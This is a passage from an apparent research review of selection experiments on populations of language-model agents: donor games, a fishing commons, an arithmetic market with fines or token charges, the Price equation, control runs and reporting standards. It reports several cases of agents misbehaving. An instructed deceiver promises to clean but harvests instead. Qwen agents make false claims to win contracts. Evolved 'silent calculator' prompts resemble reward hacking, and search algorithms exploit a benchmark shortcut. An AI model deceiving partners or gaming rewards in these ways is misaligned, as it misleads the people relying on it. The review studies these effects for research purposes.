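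This experiment involves much less selection than the 512-user simulations. No agent copies another's strategy directly or replaces one that did badly, because the first death ends the run. The agents rewrite their own texts after seeing how others fared, and they choose among policies by voting. In the 512-user simulations, the texts stay fixed and labels spread according to their payoffs. In both, imitating successful individuals does little to protect a shared resource, since individuals can succeed by overusing it.

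### Would names and messages help?

The pessimistic result for groups of 64 comes from games in which players were anonymous and could not communicate. The prompt that asked for strategies stated both conditions, so no program could keep a record of individual free riders or propose a division of labour. This ruled out reputation, which supported cooperation in some donor games. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* suggests reputation, communication and limits on agents' actions as remedies for large groups, but does not test them.

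Messages alone may leave cooperative agents worse off. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had four Gemma 3 12B agents choose between harvesting apples and cleaning up waste. Only harvesters earned apples, but the orchard would fail unless enough agents cleaned. The researchers told one agent to deceive the other three, and told those three to be benevolent. When the agents could send messages, the deceiver's earnings rose from 3.76 to 7.13 apples per round, while the others' fell from 2.14 to 1.38 each. In 43% of the rounds in which the deceiver harvested, it had promised to clean.

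In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, messages had the opposite effect, helping honest agents recover from accidental defections. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the measured payoffs to model selection in that game, the deceptive type died out. They argue that the results differ because an agent can stop cooperating with a dishonest partner but cannot exclude one member of a group from a shared benefit. Their deceiver had explicit instructions to mislead, unlike the selfish strategies in the 512-user simulations, so ordinary selfish agents might do less damage with messages.

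Unlike agents in the large anonymous groups, those in the fishing village could identify each other, see how much everyone fished, fine offenders and vote on rules. Yet their populations survived for an average of only about 23 rounds in the three models tested with both voting and social learning. The pessimistic result therefore probably depends partly on anonymity and silence, but removing them would not guarantee cooperation. Gupta and colleagues always used ten agents and did not test language-model populations without fines or with hidden identities. A direct test would give the 512 users' strategies access to individual records, then add messages and exclusion separately, in groups of four and 64.

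## Selection by market payment on agents that do not know the rules

Pilgrim and colleagues had agents solve arithmetic problems in a simulated market without telling them that answers earned money, what reduced their earnings, or that an agent without money would disappear. Unlike the agents in the donor game and the fishing village, these agents did not know what they could gain, so they could not plan for it.

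### Two markets for arithmetic

Each run had 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, all the agents received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), with new five-digit numbers each time. The researchers switched off the model's "extended thinking", so agents could work through a problem only in their ordinary output. Agents had no memory of earlier rounds and never learned whether their answers were right.

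Only the system prompts differed. The model wrote the 20 founders' prompts by applying the revision prompt to one two-sentence ancestor.

Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 units for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer but nothing for tokens. In the other, they paid 1 unit for each output token but nothing for wrong answers. The researchers ran each market ten times and a neutral condition without money another ten times.

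### When an agent goes bankrupt

Under fines, an agent that always errs gains 100 units and loses 500 in each round. Its balance falls to 600, then 200, then −200, so it goes bankrupt after the third round. Under token charges, an agent that uses 400 tokens a round loses 300 units a round. Its balance falls to 700, 400, 100 and then −200, so it goes bankrupt after the fourth round.

In general, an agent that is right with probability *a* can expect its balance under fines to change by

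100 − 500(1 − *a*) = 500*a* − 400

units per round, so it has to be right 80% of the time to break even. With token charges, an agent that uses *t* tokens gains 100 − *t* units, and breaks even at 100 tokens.

| Market | Agent | Average change per round | Bankrupt after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | Always wrong | −400 | 3 rounds |
| Fines | Right 37% of the time | −215 | about 5 rounds |
| Fines | Right 94% of the time | +70 | probably never |
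| Token charges | 400 tokens per answer | −300 | 4 rounds |
| Token charges | 309 tokens per answer | −209 | 5 rounds |
| Token charges | 160 tokens per answer | −60 | 17 rounds |
| Token charges | 100 tokens per answer | 0 | never |

The founders were right 37% of the time and used about 310 tokens, so the two markets were almost equally difficult for them. Later, accuracy under fines rose well above the break-even point, and bankruptcies averaged only 0.74 per round. Under token charges, average use fell to 160 tokens, which was still too many to break even and probably explains why bankruptcies there averaged 1.99 per round.

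### Thirty runs

In the neutral condition, removal and copying were random. The researchers chose two removals per round so that turnover would match or exceed that of both markets. Turnover almost exactly matched that of the market with token charges, but was 2.7 times that of the market with fines.

The table gives averages over ten runs. Arrows lead from the first round to the last.

| | Fines | Token charges | Neutral |
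|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share of the final population | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Every run with token charges ended with lower accuracy and lower token use than every run with fines. The prompts changed accordingly. Late agents under fines had instructions such as "Accuracy always takes precedence over speed" and "you think out loud". Prompts under token charges included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". These last two read like attempts to save money, although the model that wrote them had no information that tokens cost anything. Pilgrim and colleagues chose these phrases as illustrations and do not report how common each one was.

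Token charges also narrowed the agents' ancestry. In eight of the ten runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. Turnover was nearly the same in both conditions, so the higher number of replacements cannot explain the difference. A founder could survive all 25 rounds under token charges only if it averaged no more than 140 tokens per answer, less than half of what founders typically used. Most founders must therefore have gone bankrupt, and the few with low token use supplied nearly all the parents. Under fines, by contrast, a founder could survive as many as seven mistakes, provided they did not come too close together at the start.

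When one founder's descendants take over, they inherit the rest of its prompt along with the instruction that saved tokens. Biologists call this hitchhiking. A phrase that all 20 final agents share may have helped their ancestors, or it may just have been in the same prompt as an instruction that did. Comparing separate runs gives better evidence, because a useless phrase is less likely to spread in several of them.

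### Why accuracy fell when only tokens had a price

Accuracy fell in the market with token charges because more accurate agents tended to use more tokens, not because the market penalised correct answers directly. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between an agent's average accuracy and its average number of tokens was *r* = 0.82, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was also 0.78 within the neutral condition, so selection did not create it.

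Biologists speak of correlated traits when selection on one trait also changes another. Suppose that accuracy rises by *b* percentage points per token, and that the agents chosen as parents use *S* tokens fewer than average. These parents will then be about

*b* × *S*

percentage points less accurate than average, although nobody looked at their answers. Between the final populations of the two markets, *b* was about 0.3. Parents that used 50 tokens fewer would then be about 15 points less accurate, and their offspring would inherit part of that difference.

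*Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that breeding for milk raised the annual yield per cow by 79% between 1964 and 2004. Over the same period, the time a cow needed to conceive grew by about 30 days, which no breeder had wanted. Since 1964, the University of Minnesota had kept an unselected herd under the same conditions as a selected one. Neither milk yield nor fertility changed in the unselected herd, so better feed or different housing could not explain the trends. That herd served the same purpose as the neutral condition in the arithmetic market, although accuracy in the neutral condition rose by 29 points.

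Written working links the traits of the arithmetic agents. Multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25 single-digit products, and each problem contains two such multiplications and a subtraction. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) point out that a middle digit of the result depends on many of these products and on the carries from lower digits. An agent that writes out its steps can look back at them, whereas a silent one must track them all internally. Silent multiplication is possible but hard to learn. A small model that Bai and colleagues trained on four-digit problems and their answers, without written steps, got less than 1% right. The same kind of model reached 100% when its training began with written steps that they gradually removed.

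But an agent can often save some tokens without losing much accuracy. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) tested 31 prompts on models from 2024. On one set of maths questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used an average of 324 tokens when it reasoned step by step, and was right 81% of the time. When it wrote only numbers or equations, it used 130 tokens and was right 77% of the time. When it gave only the final answer, it used 8 tokens and was right 48% of the time. They found that most questions require a minimum number of tokens, below which the model fails however it writes out its reasoning.

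The payment of 100 units was probably below that minimum for the market's problems, since accurate agents under fines used well over 400 tokens and agents averaging 160 were nearly always wrong. If so, no agent could work carefully and stay solvent, and once selection had removed the padding it had to remove the working itself. If the researchers had paid 500 units per answer, most founders would have made a profit without changing how they worked. Hardly any would have gone bankrupt, so there would have been little evolution. The collapse in accuracy therefore depends on the size of the payment as well as on what it was for.

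The correlation could also be weaker, or even negative, with other models and tasks. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared shorter and longer versions of the same reasoning plan. In models trained to reason, the extra length made almost no difference to accuracy. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. A charge per token could improve the answers of a model that reasons past the point where accuracy peaks.

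### How much of the change was selection

Accuracy rose by 57 points under fines and by 29 points in the neutral runs, which had no selection, so revision alone may account for half the improvement. Pilgrim and colleagues do not treat the neutral rise as established, because its *p*-value went from 0.039 to 0.117 when they corrected for 12 tests. However, the non-significant result is only weak evidence that revision had no effect. Their test statistic implies that accuracy fell in at most two of the ten neutral runs, and average token use also rose. The revision prompt probably does favour more careful agents, but ten runs are too few to estimate the size of the effect well.

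Part of the rise in accuracy may be due to differences in the difficulty of the arithmetic problems. All agents in a round solved the same problem, so across ten runs the first and last rounds contain only ten problems each. If the last ten happened to be easier, accuracy would have risen in every condition. Comparing the three conditions in the final round is not affected by this, because they all used the same problems.

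In that comparison, the researchers could attribute three of the four market changes to selection. They paired each of a market's ten runs with each of the ten neutral runs, for 100 pairs.

| Change | Pairs in which the market run ended higher than the neutral run | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Higher accuracy under fines | 84 | 0.041 |
| More tokens under fines | 67 | 0.212 |
| Lower accuracy under token charges | 4 | 0.005 |
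| Fewer tokens under token charges | 0 | 0.002 |

The results under token charges are by far the most convincing. Revision seems to have raised accuracy, so selection had to counteract that rise to lower it. Because turnover was nearly equal, the fairest measure of selection's effect is the gap between 10% and 67% accuracy, about twice the fall from the starting level of 37%.

The rise in accuracy under fines is less certain, with an adjusted *p*-value just below the usual limit of 0.05. But the neutral condition probably overstates how much revision contributed to that rise, because its prompts were revised more often. Across the ten neutral runs, 480 revised prompts came into use after the founders, compared with 186 under fines. By the final round, an average neutral prompt had been through 2.4 revisions. If 2.4 revisions add 29 points, one adds about 12. A typical prompt under fines had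 perhaps been through one revision, so revision alone might explain about 12 of the 57 points instead of 29. This estimate is rough, because selection may favour prompts with more or fewer revisions. Counting each final agent's ancestors in the published prompts would help check it.

A neutral condition with 0.74 removals per round would have better matched the market with fines. Even then, the contributions of revision and selection would not simply add up, because selection can only spread careful prompts that revision has already produced.

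### One model, one task and two prices

Pilgrim and colleagues present the study as a demonstration. They used a single model to solve the problems and revise the prompts. They chose five-digit numbers because about half the answers in a pilot were correct, which left room for accuracy to rise or fall. They also used the pilot to tune the revision prompt, the population size and the number of rounds. These choices are reasonable for showing that a market can have such effects, but they leave open how often the effects would occur without tuning.

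They describe the design as "akin to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function", and it closely resembles one. The agents never trade, compete for customers or set prices, so an agent would earn the same in any population. The other agents affect only whether it becomes a parent. Apart from its aim, the market differs from ordinary prompt optimisation mainly in its bankruptcy rule.

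An optimiser can also select for accuracy and low token use together. *MO-CAPO* (Büssing, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) evolves prompts for both traits and returns a range, from prompts that use the fewest tokens to those that are most accurate. Users then choose the compromise they want. In a market with fixed prices, the prices determine that compromise.

Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a market with both fines for wrong answers and token charges as a next experiment. Their averages allow a rough prediction. The final agents under fines were right 84 percentage points more often than those under token charges, so with a fine of 500 units they would save 420 units per round. They also used 283 more tokens, so they would do better overall as long as a token cost less than about 1.5 units. At the existing price of 1 unit, they should therefore have the advantage, although both kinds of agent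 would lose money unless the payment per answer went up. Selection might also produce agents that do better than either, with working that is short but sufficient.

A market in which agents pay each other can evolve useful preparatory work without setting a separate price for it. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built such a market as an engineering method in *Economy of Minds*. Agents bid for the right to take the next step in solving a problem, and the winner pays its bid to the agent that took the previous step. An agent can therefore profit from preparatory work if that work leads to a state that others will pay to continue from. Bankrupt agents disappear, and rich ones leave mutated copies.

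On a set of maths problems, a population of Llama-3.1-8B agents, each limited to short outputs, improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, but the average was 43.9%. One unrestricted agent scored 51.9%, so the market did not reliably beat a single agent. Money in this market ultimately came from solving the task, unlike in a market that pays for any answer and charges for words.

### What remains without strategy

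The populations adapted to prices that no agent knew about. The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that real markets can work like this. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might think they had planned well. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict this pattern without knowing the travellers' reasons. In Alchian's account, firms likewise survive if they make a profit, whether through foresight or luck.

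Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested how much of a market's efficiency comes from its rules by replacing human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. When the programs could not trade at a loss, the auctions captured nearly all the possible gains from trade. Those traders did not evolve, so the result came entirely from the trading rules, whereas the result in the arithmetic market came from payment, removal and inheritance together.

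Experiments that let agents strategise cannot separate these causes from the agents' own reasoning. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents competed for a client's contract, and the client could not check their claims. After each contest, an agent reviewed what happened and rewrote its own instructions. When the prompt permitted deception, one Qwen model's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after such a revision, and it made false claims more often. But the experiment did not apply selection to a population, and the agent knew what winning required. The change could have come from ordinary reasoning about how to win, helped by a strong initial tendency to deceive. Before any revision, and without permission to deceive, the six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-turn bids.

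The silent calculators had no such knowledge. Their behaviour resembles reward hacking, in which a system collects a reward without doing the work the reward was meant to encourage, but each agent was following its prompt rather than pursuing the payment. Asking the agents about their motives would have revealed nothing about the token charge, because it appeared only in the code that calculated their balances.

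The process still involved some intelligence, because the model revising the prompts had information about the task. It could write coherent instructions to work silently or check every step, and payment determined which ones spread. Anyone who knew the price of a token could have predicted that token use would fall, but predicting the collapse in accuracy also required knowing how Claude Sonnet 4.6 does multiplication.

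## Telling selection from revision, drift and luck

A population of agents may give away more after ten generations than at the start for several reasons. Generous agents may have survived more often, or the model may have made strategies more generous each time it rewrote them. Stingier agents may have disappeared by chance, or the same strategies may have led to larger gifts because the partners had changed. Any of these would produce the same rising line on a chart, so an experimenter needs some arithmetic and several control runs to tell them apart.

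### The Price equation

George Price devised an equation that divides the change in a population's average into two parts. One part comes from differences in how many descendants agents leave, and the other from differences between agents and their descendants. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) writes it as

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + ⟨*w*Δ*z*⟩.

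Here *z* is the trait, such as the percentage of its units that an agent gives away, and Δ*z̄* is the change in the population's average. An agent's relative fitness, *w*, is its number of descendants divided by the average number. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more descendants. Δ*z* is the average difference between an agent and its descendants, and the angle brackets denote an average over the original agents.

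For example, twelve agents might give 50% on average, with the six survivors giving 55% and the other six 45%. The model then writes six new strategies based on the survivors' strategies, and the new agents give 59%. If the survivors still give 55%, the new average is 57%, a rise of 7 percentage points.

A survivor counts as its own descendant. With one new agent each, the survivors have two descendants and the others none, so *w* is 2 for survivors and 0 for the rest. The covariance is the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of the two averages:

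(2 × 55 + 0 × 45) / 2 − 1 × 50 = 5.

Of each survivor's two descendants, one gives the same as before and the other gives 4 points more, so Δ*z* is 2. The second term is therefore

(2 × 2 + 0) / 2 = 2.

Selection accounts for 5 of the 7 points and revision for 2. The result is the same if all six survivors are joint parents of every new agent, as in the donor game.

*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) calls this division "an accounting correspondence". That is a useful warning, because the first term, selection, measures how much the survivors differed from the population for whatever reason they survived, and so includes drift. If donations vary between agents with a standard deviation of 10 points, six survivors picked at random will typically differ from the average of all twelve by about 3 points, and will be at least 5 points more generous than that average in about 4% of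 cases. If revision keeps the standard deviation at 10 points, nine rounds of random replacement can easily move the average by 9 points in either direction. Only repeated runs can show whether the selection term is positive on average.

Researchers can also split the equation's first term into selection among groups and selection within them. *Cultural multilevel selection* does this and leaves the second term unanalysed, because it examines only the two levels of selection. But when a language model rewrites the strategies in an experiment, the second term may account for most of the change.

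### When survivors have new partners

The example assumed that survivors still give 55% in the next generation. But many donor-game strategies respond to what others have given, so survivors may give more when newcomers are generous, even if the survivors' strategy texts haven't changed.

Suppose that the survivors now give 58% and the new agents again give 59%. The average is 58.5%, a rise of 8.5 points. The Price equation assigns 5 points to selection and 3.5 to differences between agents and their descendants. Only half a point of that 3.5 comes from revision, because the new agents are half the population and give only 1 point more than the survivors under the same conditions. The other 3 points come from the change of partners.

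Partners can also distort the selection term. An agent with an average strategy that follows its partners' example will give more if it happens to meet generous ones, and it may also receive more from them. It then seems to have survived because its strategy was generous, when it was actually helped by its partners.

Testing strategies against one fixed population removes most of these effects. Vallinder and Hughes suggested this test but did not run it. An experimenter could save every strategy text from a run, choose eleven of them as permanent partners, and insert the others one at a time. Each strategy would play the same number of games from the same starting position. The experimenter could then use the donations from these tests in the Price equation instead of those from the original games.

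This would be computationally feasible. A run of the donor game produces 12 strategies in the first generation and six in each of the next nine, for a total of 66. One test game needs 72 donation decisions, so testing every strategy once takes about 4,750 decisions, compared with 1,440 in the original run. A smaller version has every strategy respond to the same 20 invented records, which takes 1,320 decisions and needs no live partners.

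The answer still depends on which partners are chosen. A strategy that rewards generosity and punishes stinginess may look generous in one population and mean in another. Testing the strategy with partners from both the first and last generations would reveal this.

### A control for each explanation

Two choices determine what a control run can measure: who survives, and whether the model rewrites the inherited text.

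| | Model rewrites inherited text | New agents receive exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| **Scores decide who survives** | Selection, revision and drift | Selection and drift |
| **Chance decides who survives** | Revision and drift | Drift only |

Pilgrim and colleagues ran both versions in the left column. Willis and colleagues and Zúñiga Bolívar ran the upper version in the right column, and used the starting shares to calculate what drift alone would do. Nobody appears to have run all four versions with the same agents and game. Doing so would show how much selection can achieve with the founders' strategies alone, and how much more it achieves when revision supplies new ones.

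Other explanations need controls of their own.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that would support the explanation | Experiments with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation bias | Random survival | The average moves in the same direction anyway | Pilgrim and colleagues |
| Informed revision | Withholding or shuffling the scores | The improvement shrinks | None as a comparison; Pilgrim and colleagues and Suzuki and Arita always withhold scores |
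| Drift | Copying without rewriting | Outcomes match the starting shares | Willis and colleagues; Zúñiga Bolívar; *Evaluating Collective Behaviour*, with rare random changes of label |
| The model's default behaviour | New agents without inherited text | The population changes just as much | None |
| Familiarity from training data | Renaming or disguising the game | Behaviour changes although the payoffs do not | In part, Suzuki and Arita, Willis and colleagues, and Zúñiga Bolívar |

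Vallinder and Hughes's design has none of these controls. They varied the value of donations and the length of the record, which tests whether the result depends on those settings but not whether selection caused it.

A neutral condition should differ from the main experiment only in who survives. In the donor game, new agents would still read that the advice came from the best-performing half, even though it no longer did, because different wording could itself change what the model writes. Turnover should also match, and the simplest way to do this is to pair the runs. For example, if three agents go bankrupt in one round of a market run, three random agents leave the neutral run in the same round. Gurkan and colleagues trace the principle to earlier work on evolving programs, in which researchers removed selection to study mutation by itself.

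Withholding scores tests whether the model improves strategies by reasoning about what succeeded. *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination* (2026) withholds them as an engineering method. The model receives the task and the current program, but not how well the program performs, and proposes several edits. The scores then determine which combination of edits to keep. Shuffling the scores instead of withholding them keeps the form of the prompt the same. In the donor game, however, the model would still know that all six agents whose scores were shuffled had survived. Using advice from six randomly chosen agents would remove that information too.

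A control run would test whether inheritance matters by giving new agents the same request as the founders and no inherited text. The population could still improve, because high scorers remain and the agents try 66 strategies in total. If the normal experiment did no better than this control, its strategies would not have built on each other, and the whole improvement could come from keeping the best of many independent attempts.

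In a related experiment, *The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes* (2026), a language model wrote search algorithms, and selection kept those that did well on test problems. In one set of runs, the best solution was always at the centre of the search space, so an algorithm could score well just by favouring the centre. With five-dimensional problems, three of the 20 final algorithms had this bias. When the best solution was elsewhere, none of the 19 final algorithms with a valid verdict had it, although biased algorithms had temporarily ranked first in three of the 20 runs. The model seems to have proposed the shortcut in both conditions, and selection kept it only where it improved scores.

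The paper notes that a clean separation requires scoring the same set of candidates under both conditions, which it did not do. Pilgrim and colleagues' published data would allow this, because agents in the arithmetic market do not affect each other's answers. Anyone can take the 680 agents from the neutral runs and calculate what each would have earned under fines and under token charges. That would show which prompts each market favours before selection has changed which prompts are available.

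### Has the model met the game before?

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about the prisoner's dilemma. If a population comes to play tit for tat, the strategy may have emerged through selection, or the model may be reproducing it from its training data.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argued that agents in a study of conventions by Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli might be reproducing published results instead of forming a convention. In that study, pairs of agents each picked a word or letter, earning 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. After many random pairings, whole populations settled on the same choice. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most models identified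 it as a coordination game and named repeating a successful choice as the best move. Many also predicted that everyone would converge.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argued that recognising the game does not explain what the population did. Every model they asked answered that it was playing with one partner. If each agent had stuck to its first successful choice, different pairs would have settled on different words and the population would not have agreed. Small groups of agents that always used another word could also overturn an established convention, which would be odd if the models were following a remembered script.

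This reply is convincing for the naming game, where the literature contains no guidance on which word should win. It is much less convincing for experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, where researchers have recommended particular strategies. Flint Ashery and colleagues say they chose a coordination game partly for this reason. When they informally tried the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other accepts or rejects it, most models' responses attributed their choices to existing research.

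The problem is widespread. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in its September 2026 version, audited 576 simulations and had six recent models guess the purpose of each from its instructions. They were right in 65% of cases overall, 77% for studies of cooperation, reciprocity and trust, and 91% for public goods and shared resources. Older models had identified the purpose of 51% of the simulations in a pilot sample, but the pilot covered different papers, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The paper concludes that more capable models are less suitable for such experiments.

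Renaming a game may do little to stop a model from recognising it. Suzuki and Arita gave the options neutral labels, but a capable model can still identify the game from its payoffs. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguises can hide a game's structure. Willis and colleagues' scenario prompts hide more at first, but the model must then adapt its plan to the openly described game. A scenario also brings its own associations, so a change in behaviour does not prove that familiarity with the game was the cause.

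Hiding information from a model works better when the model doesn't need that information for its task. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) describes a system in which Claude Sonnet revised programs for ranking genes as possible drug targets. The model saw only columns of numbers, without gene or disease names, so it could not favour a gene it had read about. Agents in a social dilemma need to know what their choices do, but the experimenter can change the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong. If each donated unit gave the recipient only half a unit, donations would shrink the group's total, and generosity would no longer be a sensible goal for the group. Agents that kept giving would probably be following a remembered pattern.

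Like language models, some people already know the theory behind the games they play. Barrie and Törnberg cite a finding that economics students are more likely than others to reach the theoretical solution in coordination games. This familiarity matters most when researchers use a population of agents as a stand-in for people who do not know the theory, or claim that selection produced a new strategy. It matters less when they are studying which of several known strategies spreads.

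### Why a run counts once

The 1,440 donations that twelve agents might make while playing one another for ten generations are not independent observations. Agents respond to each other, new agents inherit from the same survivors, and half of each generation carries over into the next. A chance event in the second generation can therefore affect every later one.

Statisticians describe the loss of information with a simple formula. If a group has *m* members and any two of them are correlated by *ρ*, the variance of the group's average is

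1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

times what it would be if they were independent. With twelve agents and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 6.5, so the twelve provide as much information as about two independent agents. If all twelve are identical, they provide as much as one. The correlation is usually unknown, so the safe procedure is to calculate one value per run and compare runs. Pilgrim and colleagues did this, which is why their tests have a sample size of ten per condition and not 200.

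Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested the effect of interaction without any inheritance. Each run had eight copies of the same Qwen model, differing only in their private briefings on how to divide a budget. In some runs, the agents discussed the budget for 30 rounds. All agents took a short personality test twice, and their answers changed more in the runs with discussion, although the test was unrelated to budgets.

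A permutation test can treat each run as one observation. There were eight runs with conversation and five without, and in one of the two budget scenarios, all eight averages were above the other five. Thirteen runs can be divided into groups of eight and five in 1,287 ways, and only one puts the eight highest averages in the conversation group, so the one-sided *p*-value is 1/1,287, or about 0.0008. With three runs in each condition, there are 20 possible divisions, so even a perfect separation gives a two-sided *p*-value of 0.10, however many agents took part.

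Conversation may not be the main cause, though. Agents that wrote a similar number of private reflections, without any partner, showed about three quarters of the same change, and the difference between talking and reflecting was not statistically significant. The correlations within runs were also small, at most about 0.13, but a correlation of that size still makes eight agents equivalent to only about four independent ones. Populations whose agents also inherit text from each other probably have much higher correlations.

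Other recent simulations differ in how they handle variation between runs. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) repeated a simulated technology forum 30 times with different random seeds and treats the variation between runs as a result to report. *The Energy Society* (2026), which studies agents under pressure to survive, used five seeds per setting and found large differences between them. It presents its results only as evidence of possible dynamics.

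Researchers should also fix the number of runs in advance. *The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes* found no significant difference after five runs per group, so it raised the number to 20. One of the two main comparisons then had a *p*-value of 0.047 before correction for multiple tests. The paper rightly calls this exploratory, because researchers who keep adding runs until a difference appears will sometimes find one by chance.

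### Is there a threshold in the donor game?

Vallinder and Hughes's suggested threshold rests on five Claude runs, in which the two failures had the lowest average donations in the first generation.

Suppose that starting generosity had no influence. The two failures could then be any two of the five runs, and the number of possible pairs is

5! / (2! × 3!) = 10.

Only one of the ten possible pairs of runs consists of the two with the lowest starting values, so chance would produce this pattern one time in ten. This is weak evidence, and weaker still because the idea came from the same five runs. The chance of finding a pattern was greater than one in ten if Vallinder and Hughes would have found it equally striking for the failures to have the two highest values, or for some other feature of the first generation to separate the runs.

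A threshold is plausible in theory. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* finds that in some multiplayer games, a tipping point in the starting reputations determines whether cooperation spreads or collapses. But the five runs would look the same if the chance of success rose gradually with initial generosity.

The ten additional Claude runs could provide a fresh test of the idea, which was not based on them, but Vallinder and Hughes do not list their first-generation donations. If four of the ten runs failed, the probability that they would be the four with the lowest starting values by chance is 1 in 210.

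An experiment would be better than more observations. Researchers could save a large stock of first-generation strategies and use them to assemble populations that start at 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%, with ten runs at each level. They could also start several runs from the same twelve founders. If identical founders sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, luck after the first generation matters as well as the starting strategies.

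### Wording, model versions and longer strategies

A result can be consistent across many runs and still depend on an arbitrary choice of wording. Besides the effects of layout, Ye and colleagues found that describing the prisoner's dilemma in moral terms increased cooperation, while changing how agents saw the history of play mostly had small effects. Researchers could not have predicted which change would matter, so they have to test several. In evolutionary experiments, the revision prompt deserves particular attention because its wording affects every generation. Researchers would learn more from ten runs with each of three equivalent wordings than from 30 runs with one.

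Repeated runs with one model also provide no evidence about other models. *The PIMMUR Principles* warns that identical copies may converge because they share a bias rather than through any social process. For a claim about language models in general, the sample size is the number of models, which was three in the donor game. Vallinder and Hughes conclude that their results count against the claim that all language models can evolve human-like cooperation. Three models can support this conclusion because one clear failure is enough to count against the claim.

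Commercial models can change during a study. Zheng and colleagues used one DeepSeek identifier for runs with interaction and another for runs without it, and did not record the exact versions, so any difference in results may partly come from a difference between models. Alternating the conditions over the same days and giving the model the same test questions at the beginning and end would reduce this risk. Suzuki and Arita used Llama 2, which is old, but anyone can keep a copy of its weights and run the same version throughout.

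Length is a poor guide to a strategy's quality, because revision can add details that do not help. A neutral condition would show whether strategies also become longer when survival is random. Researchers can test what a clause does by deleting it and replaying the strategy in the fixed population. Novelty is also a poor guide. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) reports that more novel proposals did not reliably lead to better results, and often came from models that moved from one idea to another without improving the good ones.

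### What a report should contain

The necessary evidence depends on the claim. Ye and colleagues ask for modest checks when a simulation only illustrates a possibility, stronger ones when it is meant to explain a mechanism, and the strongest when it informs policy. "Selection made these agents more cooperative" is a claim about a mechanism. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) similarly accepts such simulations only within limits that their methods can justify. A report that credits selection should contain at least the following:

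- the exact model version, the dates of the runs, the temperature and every prompt, including the revision prompt;
- the population size, the replacement rule and the number of runs, with a statement of whether the researchers chose that number in advance;
- the first and last values of every run, including the failures;
- a neutral condition with the same turnover and the same revision prompt;
- a comparison of early and late strategies in one fixed population;
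- every strategy text, with its score and its parents;
- results for a second model and a second wording, or a claim limited to the ones tested.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that testing every possible variation would be too expensive for many laboratories. A neutral condition is usually affordable. At 2024 prices, ten neutral runs of the donor game would have cost about $100 even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most expensive of the three models.

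## What the experiments say about AI systems in use

A well-controlled experiment can show that selection changed a population of agents in a simulated game. Whether something similar happens to the assistants people use depends on how closely the way products are replaced resembles the way agents are replaced in the experiment.

In the proposed correspondence between the experiments and AI systems in use, users drop their assistant when they see that a colleague's gets better results. The provider losing users then rewrites its assistant's system prompt or replaces the underlying model. Instructions that keep users therefore spread, whether or not anyone planned it. Vallinder and Hughes had successive model releases in mind, while *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* simulated the users. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the bankruptcies in their experiments to owners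 trying different prompts for their agents, discontinuing those that perform poorly and copying those that perform well.

### Variation, transmission and selection among products

Deployed assistants vary in their models, prompts and tools, but much of this variation comes from deliberate design. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that engineers can make large leaps because they partly understand what a change will do. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, expects that changes will also differ from random DNA mutations once AI systems design their successors. The more designers understand the effects of their changes, the less of an improvement is due to selection among products.

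There is also less variation than the number of agents suggests. If three products have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, their variety equals that of

1 / (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 2.6

equally common products, even if millions of copies are running. A provider that changes its prompt can alter half the population overnight without any user switching. Most of the experiments put a single model behind every agent, and some replaced many agents at the same moment. Real products run on different models and appear on different dates, so a new assistant has to succeed among established ones.

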